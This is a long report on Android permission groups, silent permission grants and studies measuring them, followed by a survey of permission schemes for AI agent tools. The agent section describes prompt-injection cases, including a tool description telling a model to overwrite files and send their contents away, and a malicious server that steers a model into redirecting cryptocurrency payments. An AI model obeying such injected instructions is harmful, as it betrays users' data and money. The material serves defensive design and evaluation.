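An app that targets Android 16 or higher must request READ_HEART_RATE to read the user's pulse. Blood oxygen and skin temperature have their own permissions, and READ_HEALTH_DATA_IN_BACKGROUND covers reading health data when the app is not in use. Health Connect, Android's store of fitness and medical data, uses the same permissions. According to Android Developers, phone apps that adopt them must also include a screen with their privacy policy.

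The older BODY_SENSORS permission covered whatever the body sensors measured, while newer ones such as READ_HEART_RATE are narrower. When an app is installed, code from the Android Open Source Project compares BODY_SENSORS and READ_HEART_RATE. If the app lacks either one, Android revokes the other, and the user has to approve access again under the new definition.

Google had been more lenient with earlier splits. If someone had approved READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, Android 13 automatically granted whichever of the three media permissions an upgraded app requested. When a phone moved from Android 9 to Android 10, an older app with location access also kept background access until its developer raised the target level. This approach spares people repeated questions and keeps apps working, but people who answered before a split benefit least from it, because Android treats their broad answer as approval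 of every part.

### The local network in Android 17

The INTERNET permission, which Android grants automatically, also let apps reach other devices on the user's home network. In Android Developers' *Local network permission*, Google gives two reasons to restrict this access: the devices on a network can serve as a fingerprint to identify the user, and they can indicate the user's location.

In Android 16, developers could switch on the restriction to test their apps, with NEARBY_WIFI_DEVICES as a temporary stand-in. Android 17 enforces it for apps that target the new version and adds a permission for it, ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK, which is classified as dangerous in the definition in the e Foundation's archive. Google has thereby moved part of what INTERNET allowed from the normal level to the dangerous one. In 2010, Barrera and colleagues had proposed dividing INTERNET by destination, although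 they wanted to separate advertising servers.

Google put the new permission in the Nearby devices group, which weakens the protection. Suppose someone allowed a speaker app to use Bluetooth in 2022:

1. In 2026, the developer updates the app to target Android 17 and lists ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK in the manifest.
2. The app requests the permission.
3. Android finds that the app already holds a Bluetooth permission from the same group and grants the request without a prompt.

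The app has gained no new access, because INTERNET had already given it access to the network, but the user has missed the chance to refuse. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 Beta Introduces the Contact Picker and the Local Network Permission* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Android 17 second beta expands privacy controls* both told readers that they might not see a prompt.

Refusals also carry over within a group. Android stops showing a group's prompt after repeated refusals, so someone who had twice refused an app's request for Bluetooth would never see its request for the local network. Google therefore resets the refusal count for ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK so that the app can ask again and explain its reason, but it does not reset earlier approvals.

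Apps that target an older version keep their access automatically if they have INTERNET, until their developers raise the target level.

### Access without a permission

Developers can avoid the local network prompt by using a picker, a screen where Android lists the available devices and the user selects one. The app can then connect only to that device. Home automation apps, which need to manage many devices over long periods, still have to request the permission.

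Android 17 includes a similar picker for contacts. It gives an app temporary access to the details that the user selects, whereas READ_CONTACTS gives access to the whole address book. Privacy Guides saw another advantage in that an app could no longer refuse to work without full access. According to Gadget Hacks' *Android 17 Beta 3 Location Privacy*, Beta 3 also added a button, drawn by Android, that gives an app the user's precise location for the current session without a dialog.

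These screens fit Google's advice in its notes for system developers, which is to avoid run-time permissions where possible because people often can't choose well when asked at the wrong time. With a picker, the user makes a selection they would have to make anyway, and the app gets access only to what they selected. Varda suggested the same approach for mail servers in 2015.

Google instead blocked ordinary apps from accessing some data. READ_PHONE_STATE had given apps identifiers that could be used to track a phone. Since Android 10, apps have needed a privileged permission to read the permanent identifiers, such as the serial number, and apps from the store normally cannot get that permission. Google also restricted three screen-capture permissions by signature, and other apps must use a function that asks for consent. These changes reduced what apps could learn, and they did not add a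 permission for users to consider.

### One switch for several permissions

Android shows a prompt when an app requests something specific, but the switches in Settings have to cover everything the app might do with a group. AICP explains that Settings shows a whole group as allowed if the app holds any permission in it. An app with only READ_CONTACTS therefore looks the same as one that can also change the address book. This overstates what the first app can currently do, but an update could add the missing permission through the automatic group grant.

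The Nearby devices group has the same limitation. A user can't turn off an app's Wi-Fi access and keep its Bluetooth access, and since Android 17 the same switch has also covered the local network. Someone who wants the speaker app to play over Bluetooth but not scan the home network can't choose this in the prompt or in Settings.

Settings gives users finer control over location than the original prompts did. It has a separate switch for precise location, which works even for older apps that weren't designed to distinguish precise from approximate location. Turning it off makes Android restart the app, according to Android Developers' *Test your app's location workflows*. Since Android 11, users can turn on background access only in Settings.

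The Android Open Source Project's *Add CALL_LOG permission group as individually controlled group* describes a version of Android for watches whose settings list READ_CALL_LOG and WRITE_CALL_LOG separately. That version already let users control the permissions in the Phone group individually. When Google moved the call-log permissions out of that group, users lost individual control over them until a programmer added the new CALL_LOG group to the list of individually controlled groups.

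Android could evidently show individual permissions on phones too. Google writes in its notes that few people revisit their choices in Settings, which is a reason not to fill it with switches. Google also forbids alternative screens for managing permissions, arguing that users and developers need one consistent model. The minority who would use switches for individual permissions therefore cannot get them from another app.

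## Studies of automatic grants within groups, 2020 to 2026

Two large studies, from 2020 and 2026, compared successive versions of apps' manifests to estimate how often updates add permissions that Android grants automatically within a group. The headline figure in both is about 17% of apps. Most of the additions they counted gave apps little new access, but a few apps used the added permissions to collect contacts, email addresses and call histories.

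### Comparing 2.9 million releases

*Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) used app files from two sources, all dating from after the release of Android 6. ApkPure, an app store independent of Google, supplied 216,492 files from 13,109 apps in every category except games. AndroZoo, a research archive at the University of Luxembourg, supplied 3,274,192 files from 794,795 apps, all originally from Google Play.

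The researchers downloaded only the first 100 kilobytes of each app file, because downloading more than three million complete apps would have taken too long and the manifest usually comes near the start of the file. This failed for about 12% of the files and left 2,865,553. They then discarded versions that targeted anything older than Android 6, because those versions do not use run-time prompts.

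They compared each remaining version with the closest earlier one. They counted an extra permission in the newer manifest as automatically granted if the older manifest already listed another from the same group. By this measure, 2,135 apps from ApkPure (about 17%) and 55,442 from AndroZoo (about 7%) had gained at least one such permission. Part of the difference may be because ApkPure supplied about 16 files per app and AndroZoo about four, which gave more chances to detect an addition in the ApkPure apps.

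Many of these additions were redundant. In AndroZoo, 39,737 apps added permission to read shared storage when they already had permission to write to it, which on Android included reading. Another 3,748 added approximate location when they already had precise location. Calciati and colleagues left such cases out of their diagrams, but the total of 55,442 must include them, because the other additions are too few to reach it.

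Excluding every app with a redundant addition leaves 11,957 apps in AndroZoo (1.5%) and 520 in ApkPure (4%). At least this many apps gained something new, since some of the excluded apps may also have made a meaningful addition.

### What apps did with the added permissions

The researchers checked whether apps used the added permissions by searching each app's code for functions that needed them, then checking whether the app could ever run those functions. Apps used at least 56% of the added permissions. The share was higher for reading text messages (75%) and for precise location (74%).

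An app's use of an added permission is weak evidence of misuse, since a messaging app, for example, may have a good reason to start reading messages. Calciati and colleagues therefore ran 400 app files by hand, monitored their network traffic and inspected a few dozen of the most suspicious more closely. They report that at least 12% of apps sent out the user's exact location, obtained through an added permission. These apps disclosed the collection in their privacy policies, but none seemed to need more than an approximate location. The sample was small and not random, so the 12% figure is weak evidence about apps in general.

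In worse cases, apps sent personal data to remote servers. Good Habit, a quiz meant to teach children manners, asked for GET_ACCOUNTS in a version of 9 August 2016. A version published two days later added READ_CONTACTS and uploaded the phone's whole contact list and permanent identifier as soon as it started. The app later disappeared from Google Play. A call-blocking app that already had access to contacts added GET_ACCOUNTS, picked out Gmail and Hotmail addresses, encrypted them and sent them to its own server.

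A keyboard app with more than 100 million installations already had READ_PHONE_STATE when it obtained READ_CALL_LOG, and it could then send the user's call history to the company. The code for this ran only when a particular screen opened, and users could not reach that screen from the app's main screen. On Android 9 or later, the app would have had to show a prompt for call log access first.

### The 2026 study

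Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, repeated the comparison on 19,324,760 files from 5,965,583 apps. These also came from AndroZoo, but from Google Play and other stores, and dated from 2013 to 2025. (The study also covers permissions that apps define themselves, some of which let one developer's app read another's data without any prompt.)

Of the 2,244,575 apps with more than one version, 381,026 (17%) added a permission from a group they already used. In the 2020 study, the figure was 7% for AndroZoo and 17% for the much smaller ApkPure sample. The researchers write that their result is of the same order as the 2020 result and take this as a sign that the problem has persisted. But the two studies also differ in the years, stores and versions they include, so they cannot show whether additions became more or less common.

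Akanji and colleagues also published counts for particular pairs of permissions, which show what apps gained. The table combines a few related pairs and shows how each rates under Android's rules.

| Already listed | Added | Count | New access without a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing shared storage | Images, video or audio | 386,890 | Little or none; the newer permissions cover files the older ones did |
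| Writing shared storage | Reading it | 177,685 | No; writing included reading |
| Precise or approximate location | Background location | 68,790 | No, for apps built for Android 10 or later; the user approves it separately |
| Precise location | Approximate location | 47,818 | No |
| Reading the phone's status | Placing calls | 26,430 | Yes |
| Approximate location | Precise location | 22,451 | Yes before Android 12; a second prompt since |
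| Listing accounts | Reading contacts | 13,164 | Yes |
| Receiving or reading text messages | Sending them | 2,293 | Yes |

The first two rows and the fourth make up about two thirds of all 928,452 additions. Most of the additions in the largest row result from Google's own changes. When Android 13 replaced READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE with three narrower permissions, developers had to list the new ones to keep access their apps already had, which appears as growth when manifests are compared.

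Storage and location together account for 88% of the additions. In the other seven groups, at most 77,513 apps added a permission, or 3.5% of those with more than one version. The 3.5% figure is a better guide than 17% to how often apps gain a different kind of access, though it leaves out some real gains in storage, such as going from reading files to writing them. The additions in the seven groups still affect many apps and include the right to place calls.

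The total of 928,452 is also too high as a count of permissions. The location figures add up exactly only if each pair of an existing permission and an added one counts separately. An app that had precise and approximate location and added background location would then count twice, and an app that had both old storage permissions and added the three media permissions would count six times. Additions per app rose from between 1.3 and 1.9 before 2022 to more than 3.5 in 2023 and 2024. Akanji and colleagues conclude that the apps still adding permissions were adding more per update, but Android 13's media permissions, counted this way, could also explain the rise.

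### From the manifest to a grant

Under the current rule, an app can gain a new permission silently only if the user has approved the permission's group, the app follows the run-time rules, and the app requests the permission. Comparing the manifests of two versions of an app doesn't show whether any of these conditions is met. Some users will have refused the group, and some apps will have listed a permission they never requested.

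The data also begin more than two years before run-time prompts existed. The 2020 study removed app versions built for older Android releases, but Akanji and colleagues do not report doing so. Such versions stayed common for years. For *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues collected settings in 2018 from 4,636 people who had installed their permission-checking app, and 61.8% had at least one app that targeted a release before Android 6. Such apps may also have added permissions silently, but because of the Play Store's 2014 rule rather than the automatic grant at run time.

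For 22.77% of the apps with an addition, the two versions came from different stores. A developer may offer one version on Google Play and another elsewhere, so possibly no phone ever updated from one to the other. Leaving these apps out reduces the share from 17% to about 13%. The researchers also found additions among apps that came only from Google Play, so mixing stores does not explain the whole result.

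Akanji and colleagues report yearly figures that do not fit their totals. The number of apps with an addition peaked at about 22,000 in 2016. Even 13 years at that peak would give 286,000 apps, far fewer than the reported total of 381,026, and that sum would count an app twice if it made additions in two years. For the Nearby devices group, they report no more than 44 additions a year but a total of 7,775, although the group has existed only since 2021. The yearly counts presumably come from a smaller part of the data, but they do not explain the difference.

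### The test on Android 16

The researchers also tested automatic grants on phones running Android 16. For each of nine permission groups, they installed an app that requested one permission, granted it, and updated the app to a version that added a second permission from the same group. They report that Android granted the second permission in all nine cases without a dialog or any notice of the update's effect.

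This is good evidence that the automatic group grant still exists. What triggered it is less clear, because Akanji and colleagues do not say whether their second version requested the added permission. If it did, the result matches Google's published rule. If the update alone was enough to grant the permission, Android 16 went beyond what Google's documentation allows. The user would see no prompt in either case, but in the second, an app would hold the extra permission even if it never used it.

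The result for location is harder to generalise because Android requires separate approvals for precise and background location. An app that already has precise location can plausibly get the approximate permission without a prompt, but it learns nothing more. The researchers do not name the pair of permissions they tested. Unless Android 16 departs from its documented behaviour, the claim that automatic grants occur in "all nine groups" can be true of location only in this harmless case.

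### Did splitting the call log help?

Akanji and colleagues report that combined additions in the SMS and call-log groups fell to 155 in 2020, 80% below 2017. They list two changes from 2018 alongside this drop. Android 9 split the Phone group, and the Play Store introduced new limits on SMS and call-log permissions.

The split is unlikely to explain much of it. The figure combines two groups, and 98% of their additions over the whole period were in the SMS group, which Google did not split. Additions of all kinds were also declining after 2016.

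The store's policy is a more plausible explanation because it applied to both groups. As Calciati and colleagues describe, it reserved their permissions for the phone's default apps for messages, calls or assistance. Most apps could no longer ask for these permissions, so they had no existing permission in either group to add to.

Measuring the effect of the split would require counting the apps that moved from a Phone permission to a call-log permission before and after Android 9. The published figures don't allow this because they list 6,911 additions of PROCESS_OUTGOING_CALLS under Phone, though Android 9 moved that permission to the new call-log group. Comparing app stores might separate the effect of the split from that of the Google Play policy, because the split applied to every app on Android 9 and the policy applied only to apps on Google Play.

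### Are malicious apps more likely to add permissions?

Akanji and colleagues sorted apps with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus programs. They labelled an app as malware if at least 20 programs had flagged any of its versions. From their percentages, about 21.5% of the flagged apps had added a permission within a group, against 16.9% of the rest. An odds ratio compares the two:

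- odds for flagged apps: 21.5 / 78.5 = 0.274
- odds for other apps: 16.9 / 83.1 = 0.203
- odds ratio: 0.274 / 0.203 = 1.35

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio was above 1 at every threshold tested, from 1.24 when ten programs had to agree to 2.67 when 39 did.

But an app with many permissions has more groups to which it can add another, and malware might simply request more permissions. The researchers therefore divided the apps into four bands by the largest number of permissions each had listed, and calculated the ratio within each band.

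| Permissions listed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.93 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.78 |
| 13 to 23 | 0.70 |
| 24 or more | 2.06 |
| All bands combined | 1.05 |

Most of the original difference disappears in the combined figure. The researchers describe the rates in the three lower bands as comparable, but a ratio of 0.70 means flagged apps were noticeably less likely to add permissions than other apps of similar size. The association appears only in apps with at least 24 permissions. That band has no upper limit, so flagged apps in it may still list more permissions than the others. Adding permissions can also move an app into a higher band, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

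"Malware" is a broad label here. Of the 6,225 flagged apps that had added permissions, 36.1% were adware, 22.2% were risky or unwanted software, and 36% were trojans or similar programs. Of all the apps that added permissions, 98.4% were not flagged. Adding a permission within a group is therefore a poor sign of bad intent, and a rule against it would mostly affect ordinary developers.

### What people think they have approved

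The automatic group grant is harder to defend because people often don't understand that "allow" covers the whole group. Shen and colleagues surveyed 359 Android and iOS users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each saw the prompts for four randomly chosen groups and picked out what an app could do once the user agreed. Only 6.1% got all four groups right, and among the 180 Android users, only 3.9% did.

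The test was demanding because one missed or mistaken choice made an answer wrong, so the results for individual choices are more informative. Of those who saw Android's contacts prompt, 90% knew that the app could read contacts, but only 33% knew that it could save new ones and 24% that it could learn the user's Google email address. The Phone group's prompt asked whether an app could "make and manage phone calls". About 79% realised that granting this let the app place a call, and 24% realised that it revealed the phone's unique identifier.

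People generally recognised the most obvious permission in a group and missed others. This matters when an app update adds one of the missed permissions without a new prompt. For example, someone who thinks the contacts prompt covers only reading has not knowingly agreed to let a later version of the app change the address book.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that people understand larger groups less well. They report a strong correlation (−0.885), but it appears to rest on four averages and is not statistically significant (p = 0.114). They also treated SMS as a group of two permissions, whereas Android's own list for Android 6 had five. SMS was among the best understood groups, with 65% of answers fully correct. Its prompt named both of the main things an app could do, "send and view SMS messages", so clear wording may matter as much as group size.

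In a second survey, of 1,200 people, Android users who understood a permission group were less likely to approve some requests. When an imaginary ride-sharing app requested calendar access, 58% of those who understood the permission allowed it, compared with 66% of those who didn't. For an energy company's app that requested the user's location, the shares were 74% and 83%. There was no clear difference for contacts. Neither survey covered what people expected to happen when an app was updated.

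### How often people refuse

An extra permission prompt protects users only if they refuse some prompts. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded real decisions with an app that ran on participants' own phones for 30 days. The 1,719 participants, from ten countries and regions, made 36,152 decisions. They refused 16.7% of the time, most often for the microphone (30%) and the calendar (25%).

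Users explained some of their decisions in short surveys afterwards. The most common reasons for refusing a permission were that the user could always grant it later (27%), didn't use the feature (25%) or thought the app shouldn't need the permission (23%). The main reasons for approving were that the user wanted a feature (37%), thought the app would not work otherwise (25%) or trusted the developer (23%). Few said they had only wanted the dialog to go away.

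Cao and colleagues found that people refused 12.2% of the permission requests they expected and 26.9% of those they did not. Users might well not expect a request that comes with an update, so they could refuse it more often than average, but this is a guess because the study did not cover updates. Waiting to ask until the user presses a new button would make the request less surprising.

The study's participants had all clicked on an advertisement and agreed to let an app monitor them for ten dollars, so they may have been less cautious than most people. They still refused one request in six, for reasons related to what the app needed. This is evidence that people don't approve run-time prompts by reflex, at least when they make about 21 such decisions a month.

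### A notice after each update

Google defends permission groups by arguing that too many prompts make people stop reading them. Akanji and colleagues tested a milder measure than another prompt, an app that compares the permissions in each updated app with those in its previous version. If an update adds a permission from a group that the user has already approved, their app displays a notification, such as "This app has gained a new permission: Read Images", with a link to Settings.

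The monitor ran for 96 days on one Pixel 7 phone with 214 apps and produced 23 notices about 13 apps, roughly one every four days. Three of those 13 apps had more than a billion installations each, and others were system software. Because the monitor reads manifests, some notices may have reported a permission that the app had not yet requested.

The researchers estimate that someone with 80 apps would get about 1.5 notices a week if each app made one addition a year. Apps on the researchers' own phone averaged about 0.4 additions a year, which would mean a notice every 11 days for someone with 80 apps.

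About 8% of the decisions that Cao and colleagues recorded were made in Settings, which leaves around 19 prompts per person in 30 days. The trial phone had seven notices in the same period. If Android had shown a prompt for each notice, interruptions would have increased by roughly a third. The increase could be larger for people who rarely install apps, because participants in Cao and colleagues' study installed an average of 42 apps in a month.

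Google's argument is therefore a reasonable case against asking about every permission separately. The trial doesn't refute it, since it ignored groups that were new to an app and counted only later additions. But fatigue is a weak reason not to tell users when an update widens an app's access, because a notice doesn't interrupt them and one every few days is a small burden. Nobody has tested whether people would read such notices or keep reading them after a year, as the trial used one phone and didn't study users.

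Users would be more likely to keep reading the notices if they left out trivial changes. People told that an app with precise location can now also learn the approximate location would only learn to ignore the next notice. Android could skip notices for such additions and for permissions that merely replace older ones. Calciati and colleagues suggested alerting the user only when an updated app uses the new permission, which would also leave out permissions that apps list but never use.

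People are unlikely to discover an automatic grant without a notice. Shen and colleagues interviewed 20 people, of whom two reviewed their permission settings regularly and eight said they never would. When the interviewers had them look at their settings, five quickly noticed an app with access they had not expected. A notice could likewise help people discover the added permission, but anyone who objected to it would still have to turn off the whole group or remove the app.

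## Permission schemes for AI agent tools, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent uses a language model to run tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the programmer Simon Willison. A tool is a program with defined inputs, such as one that writes a file or sends an email. The model requests a tool through a tool call, which names the tool and supplies the inputs. The software around the model then runs the tool and returns the result. Many tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced this open standard in 2024.

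Researchers have proposed controls on these tools that resemble Android's permission list, levels, groups or manifest. None of the designs below uses all four as Android does, and only AgentBound takes its list of permissions from Android.

A developer writes an app's code in advance and can work out which permissions it needs, whereas an agent's model chooses each action as it runs. Text in a web page or an email can cause the model to follow an attacker's instructions, which is known as prompt injection. A permission scheme for agents therefore has to limit what an agent can do when an attacker has misled it, as well as what a malicious server can do.

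### Servers with the user's own rights

Unlike an Android app, which starts in a sandbox, an MCP server on someone's computer typically starts with all the rights of the person who runs it. It can read their private files, including their login keys for other machines, and send them anywhere. MCP defines how agents and servers exchange messages but leaves enforcing permissions to the software that runs the agent.

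Servers follow no common rule for checking authorization. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes three patterns. Some servers accept every tool call without checking. Many request authorization once, store it, and reuse it for later calls, regardless of which agent makes them. A smaller number request it again when a different agent connects.

An MCP server that reuses a stored authorization can let a second agent use an approval the user gave to the first. This goes further than Android's automatic group grant, which applies only to the app the user approved.

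### How AgentBound derived its list

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) present a framework that makes MCP servers declare the access they need and blocks everything else. To find out what these declarations should contain, they searched for academic papers on applications of AI agents. They found 23, discarded 12 that dealt with non-technical questions, and extracted 16 uses of agents from the remaining 11.

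They then broke each use down into technical actions and matched every action to the closest Android permission. A personal assistant, for example, needed INTERNET, READ_CALENDAR, POST_NOTIFICATIONS and the two storage permissions. Medical uses needed BODY_SENSORS, and route planning needed both location permissions.

Most MCP servers run on desktop computers, so the researchers compared the result with the permission system of Apple's macOS and revised it. They removed permissions that depended on mobile hardware, such as BODY_SENSORS, and merged specific permissions into general ones, such as precise and approximate location into a single location permission. They also added permissions that desktop programs need but that none of the uses had required, covering the clipboard, running processes and environment variables (settings that a program reads from the system, often including passwords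 for online services).

AgentBound calls its permissions capabilities. The published list has 18, although the evaluation counts 17:

| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Filesystem | Read, write and delete files |
| System | Read and set environment variables; run commands; list, stop or interact with processes |
| Network | Connect to other machines; accept connections; use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
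| Others | Location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to it |

The list has no risk levels. A server must declare both deleting files and playing a sound, and the scheme does not mark either as more serious. The five categories only organise the list, so a server that declares permission to read files does not also get permission to delete them. However, a note in the paper allows an implementation to treat writing and deleting as one capability, which may explain the missing eighteenth capability.

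The list also describes a computer's resources more than the user's affairs. The personal assistant had needed READ_CALENDAR, but the final list has no entry for calendars. An agent needs the same network capability to read an online calendar, send an email or check the weather. AgentBound still separates these uses to some extent, because approval covers particular addresses.

### From the manifest to a running server

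Each server comes with a manifest, which contains a short description of its purpose and the capabilities it needs. This works much like an Android manifest, except that declaring a capability only makes a more specific request possible. Bühler and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes documentation for a program. It uses one server to handle files and another to fetch web pages:

1. The file server's manifest declares reading and writing, and the other server's manifest declares network access.
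2. When the agent first runs, it has to turn these general capabilities into specific permissions. It asks to read the folder that contains the program, to write to a README file, and to connect to a documentation website.
3. The user approves these requests in a dialog.
4. AgentBound starts each server in a container, an isolated environment that has access only to the approved files and network addresses.
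5. If the agent asks for something that a manifest does not cover, such as environment variables, AgentBound stops the execution.

The developer can put fixed details in the manifest, such as the one address a weather server always uses. Permissions that change from run to run, such as access to a different folder, need the user's consent each time.

One "allow" therefore covers a particular folder or address, much as Android's newer pickers share only the photos or contacts that the user selects.

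Suppose an attacker changes the description of the file server's tool to tell the model to overwrite every file it reads and send the contents to another website. Even if the model doesn't recognise the attack and obeys, both actions fail because the container gives read-only access to the program's folder and blocks connections to unapproved addresses.

The container can control access to individual files, environment variables and network addresses. For the camera and microphone, it can only allow or block access to the whole device, and Bühler and colleagues suggest that finer control would need a separate trusted program.

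### What the 80.9% figure measures

For their evaluation, the researchers chose the 300 MCP servers with the most stars on GitHub and were able to download 296. A language model wrote five draft manifests for each server from its code and documentation, and a second model combined the drafts into one.

Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed to make network connections, 79.6% to read environment variables and 74.1% to read files. The network figure is almost the same as the 83% that Pew Research Center reported for Android apps. A plain warning about network access would therefore barely distinguish one server from another, which is a good reason to ask about addresses instead.

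The paper's abstract gives 80.9% as the accuracy of the generated manifests. This number comes from the developers of 96 of the servers. The researchers posted each manifest on the server's GitHub page and asked whether it was correct and complete. From the percentages they report, the outcomes were:

- no reply: 71
- accepted as correct and complete: 17
- rejected as inaccurate: 4
- still under discussion: 4

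Only 25 of the 96 developers replied. The 80.9% matches the share of accepted manifests among those with a verdict, 17 / (17 + 4), so it is based on 21 answers. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92%. The sample may also be biased, since developers who answer messages may document their code better.

The replies also mention no missing capabilities, which the researchers present as 100% recall. However, when two of them wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared these with the generated ones, only 28 of the 48 (58%) matched completely. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 individual decisions (96.4%). In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest had left out something that the human had included.

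Some developers probably confirmed a manifest without checking it line by line. Leaving out a needed permission is the safer error, because the server fails instead of gaining access it shouldn't have. Developers rejected manifests for the opposite error, which was including permissions the server didn't need. One pointed out that his server only called online services and didn't need to read files.

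### Attacks inside the permitted boundary

The researchers also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight attacks, partly stopped another, and missed five. For example, a maps server that secretly switched to a different internet address failed to connect because the user had approved only Google's.

The missed attacks needed only permitted access. One used a server that supposedly told the time, but whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a second server. The second server had permission to make payments, so AgentBound allowed the altered payment. Android has the same limitation, since an app with SEND_SMS can send messages whether or not the user wants them sent.

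The tests show what the container can block when its settings are right. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves, and a tester approved the requests, so the results do not show whether ordinary users would approve the right folders and addresses. Containers added only a few tenths of a second when a server started and less than a millisecond to later operations.

### SemaClaw's two tiers

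A design with levels but no fixed list of permissions comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, which describes open-source software for personal agents. It sorts tools into two tiers:

- **Internal tools** come with the software and run without asking the user. They include searching the agent's memory, managing its workspace and passing tasks to other agents.
- **External tools** reach beyond the agent's own environment, and by default each call needs approval. They include file operations, requests to online services and any MCP server that the user has installed.

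When an agent calls an external tool, SemaClaw pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and proposed inputs to the Telegram chat where the user already talks to the agent, with buttons to approve or deny the call. If the user denies it, SemaClaw notifies the agent, which can then try something else. Each request has its own number, so several agents can wait for answers at once.

The two tiers look like Android's normal and dangerous levels, but an approval here covers a single call, while an Android approval lasts until the user revokes it. An agent that reads 30 files through an external tool could need 30 approvals under the default rule. The user does see the actual file name or message each time, which an Android prompt does not show.

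Zhu and colleagues justify the internal tier by saying that its tools cannot affect systems outside the agent. However, their list of built-in tools that need no approval includes one that delivers outbound messages. This is harmless if the tool only writes to the user's own chat. If it can write to other people, the tier reflects where the tool came from better than what it can do. Android's privileged flag similarly favours apps that the phone maker chose to include.

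### Fifteen permissions, five subjects and three tiers

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a scheme for companies that classifies each permission twice, by subject and by risk. It has 15 permissions in five subject categories:

| Category | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Code | Read source code; propose a change to it; run code |
| Knowledge | Read the internal wiki; read and write in the issue tracker |
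| Communication | Read and write in the team chat; read email; send email outside the company |
| Data | Read customer records; read databases; make web requests |
| Session | Read uploaded files; export a file |

Each permission also has one of three risk tiers. The system refuses Tier 1 permissions by default, grants Tier 2 permissions with a justification, and allows Tier 3 permissions by default. Permissions on the same subject can be in different tiers. Proposing a change to source code is in Tier 1, though it is a Code permission. Of the two Session permissions, exporting a file is in Tier 2 and reading an uploaded file is in Tier 3.

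An agent does not ask the user for these permissions. For each task, the system combines three checks:

`granted = allowed for the department AND needed for the task, minus prohibited combinations`

For example, an engineer might ask an agent to summarise a page of the internal wiki. The engineering department may use 13 of the permissions, but a classifier, which is a separate language model, reads the request and predicts that the task needs only the one for reading the wiki. The agent receives only that permission. The risk tiers affect this second check, because the classifier must be more confident for the system to grant a high-risk permission than a low-risk one.

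The third check deals with permissions that are dangerous together. An agent that can read a database and send email outside the company could leak the data if a hidden instruction misled it. If the first two checks would grant both permissions, the third removes the one to send email. Android has no comparable rule for pairs such as READ_CONTACTS and INTERNET.

### Why the subject should not decide the approval

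On Android, an app that may read text messages can automatically obtain the right to send them because both permissions are in the same group. Noyan's scheme puts reading email and sending it outside the company under Communication, but having the first permission doesn't help an agent get the second. The system evaluates each permission against the task and applies a stricter standard to the riskier one. The categories are "descriptive, not structural", so a company could rearrange them without changing what any agent may do.

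Noyan rejected a combined permission for all internal searches because no single credential would correspond to it. Every permission in the scheme matches something a company can issue or withhold, such as an access token for the chat system. He also separated read permissions from write permissions wherever the risks differed, since reading can leak data, while writing can let an agent impersonate someone or make lasting changes.

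The scheme doesn't need groups to limit the number of prompts because the classifier grants permissions instead of the user. But an attacker who can influence the wording of a task may be able to make the classifier grant more permissions, up to the department's limit and subject to the prohibited combinations.

The classifier also decides before the agent starts work, so it has the same problem as Android's old installation screen. An agent investigating a fault may at first need only the issue tracker. The ticket may then lead it to the source code, and it may have to run the code to reproduce the fault. Unless the system predicts all this from the first request, the agent cannot finish. Android 6 dealt with this problem by letting apps request permissions when they needed them.

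### How well people and models agreed on the labels

Noyan has not yet tested the complete system. The paper instead provides 600 office tasks, set in a fictional company with six departments, for training a classifier. One language model wrote the tasks without seeing the list of permissions, and a separate pass labelled each task with the permissions it needed.

A human reviewer independently labelled 60 of the tasks, which gave 688 yes-or-no decisions to compare. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.1% of them. Since most tasks need few permissions, two people who mostly answered "no" would often agree by chance, so Noyan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 65%:

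`kappa = (0.971 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.917`

The labels matched exactly for 68.3% of complete tasks. The same reviewer then rechecked the disagreements and attributed ten to his own mistakes and eight to the model's. Kappa rose to 0.967, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement was much lower on how sensitive each task's data was. The human and the model chose the same label (low, medium or high) for only 60% of tasks. They disagreed mainly on the tasks the model labeled "medium", which the human split almost evenly among all three levels. Noyan dropped these labels from the scoring. They are separate from the three risk tiers, which he assigned to the permissions himself without asking anyone else to check them.

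The exercise also revealed gaps in the departments' limits. At first, 46 tasks needed a permission that the department lacked, and the need was often sensible. A security team, for example, had to read email from outside. Noyan widened some limits, clarified the company's policy and generated the tasks again, after which three such tasks remained.

### MCP's tool annotations

MCP has its own way to describe the risk of a tool. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a post on its blog:

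| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | True |

Labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" describe a tool's effects, which Android's levels largely leave out. An agent's software could use them to run a read-only tool immediately and ask the user before running a destructive one. The labels don't mark everything that a user cannot undo. A server could fairly label a tool that sends email as non-destructive, because it adds a message and deletes nothing, but the user can't take back a sent email.

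By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may change things, destroy data and contact outside systems. Akanji and colleagues point out that Android has the opposite default for permissions that apps define themselves, which get the normal protection level unless the developer chooses another.

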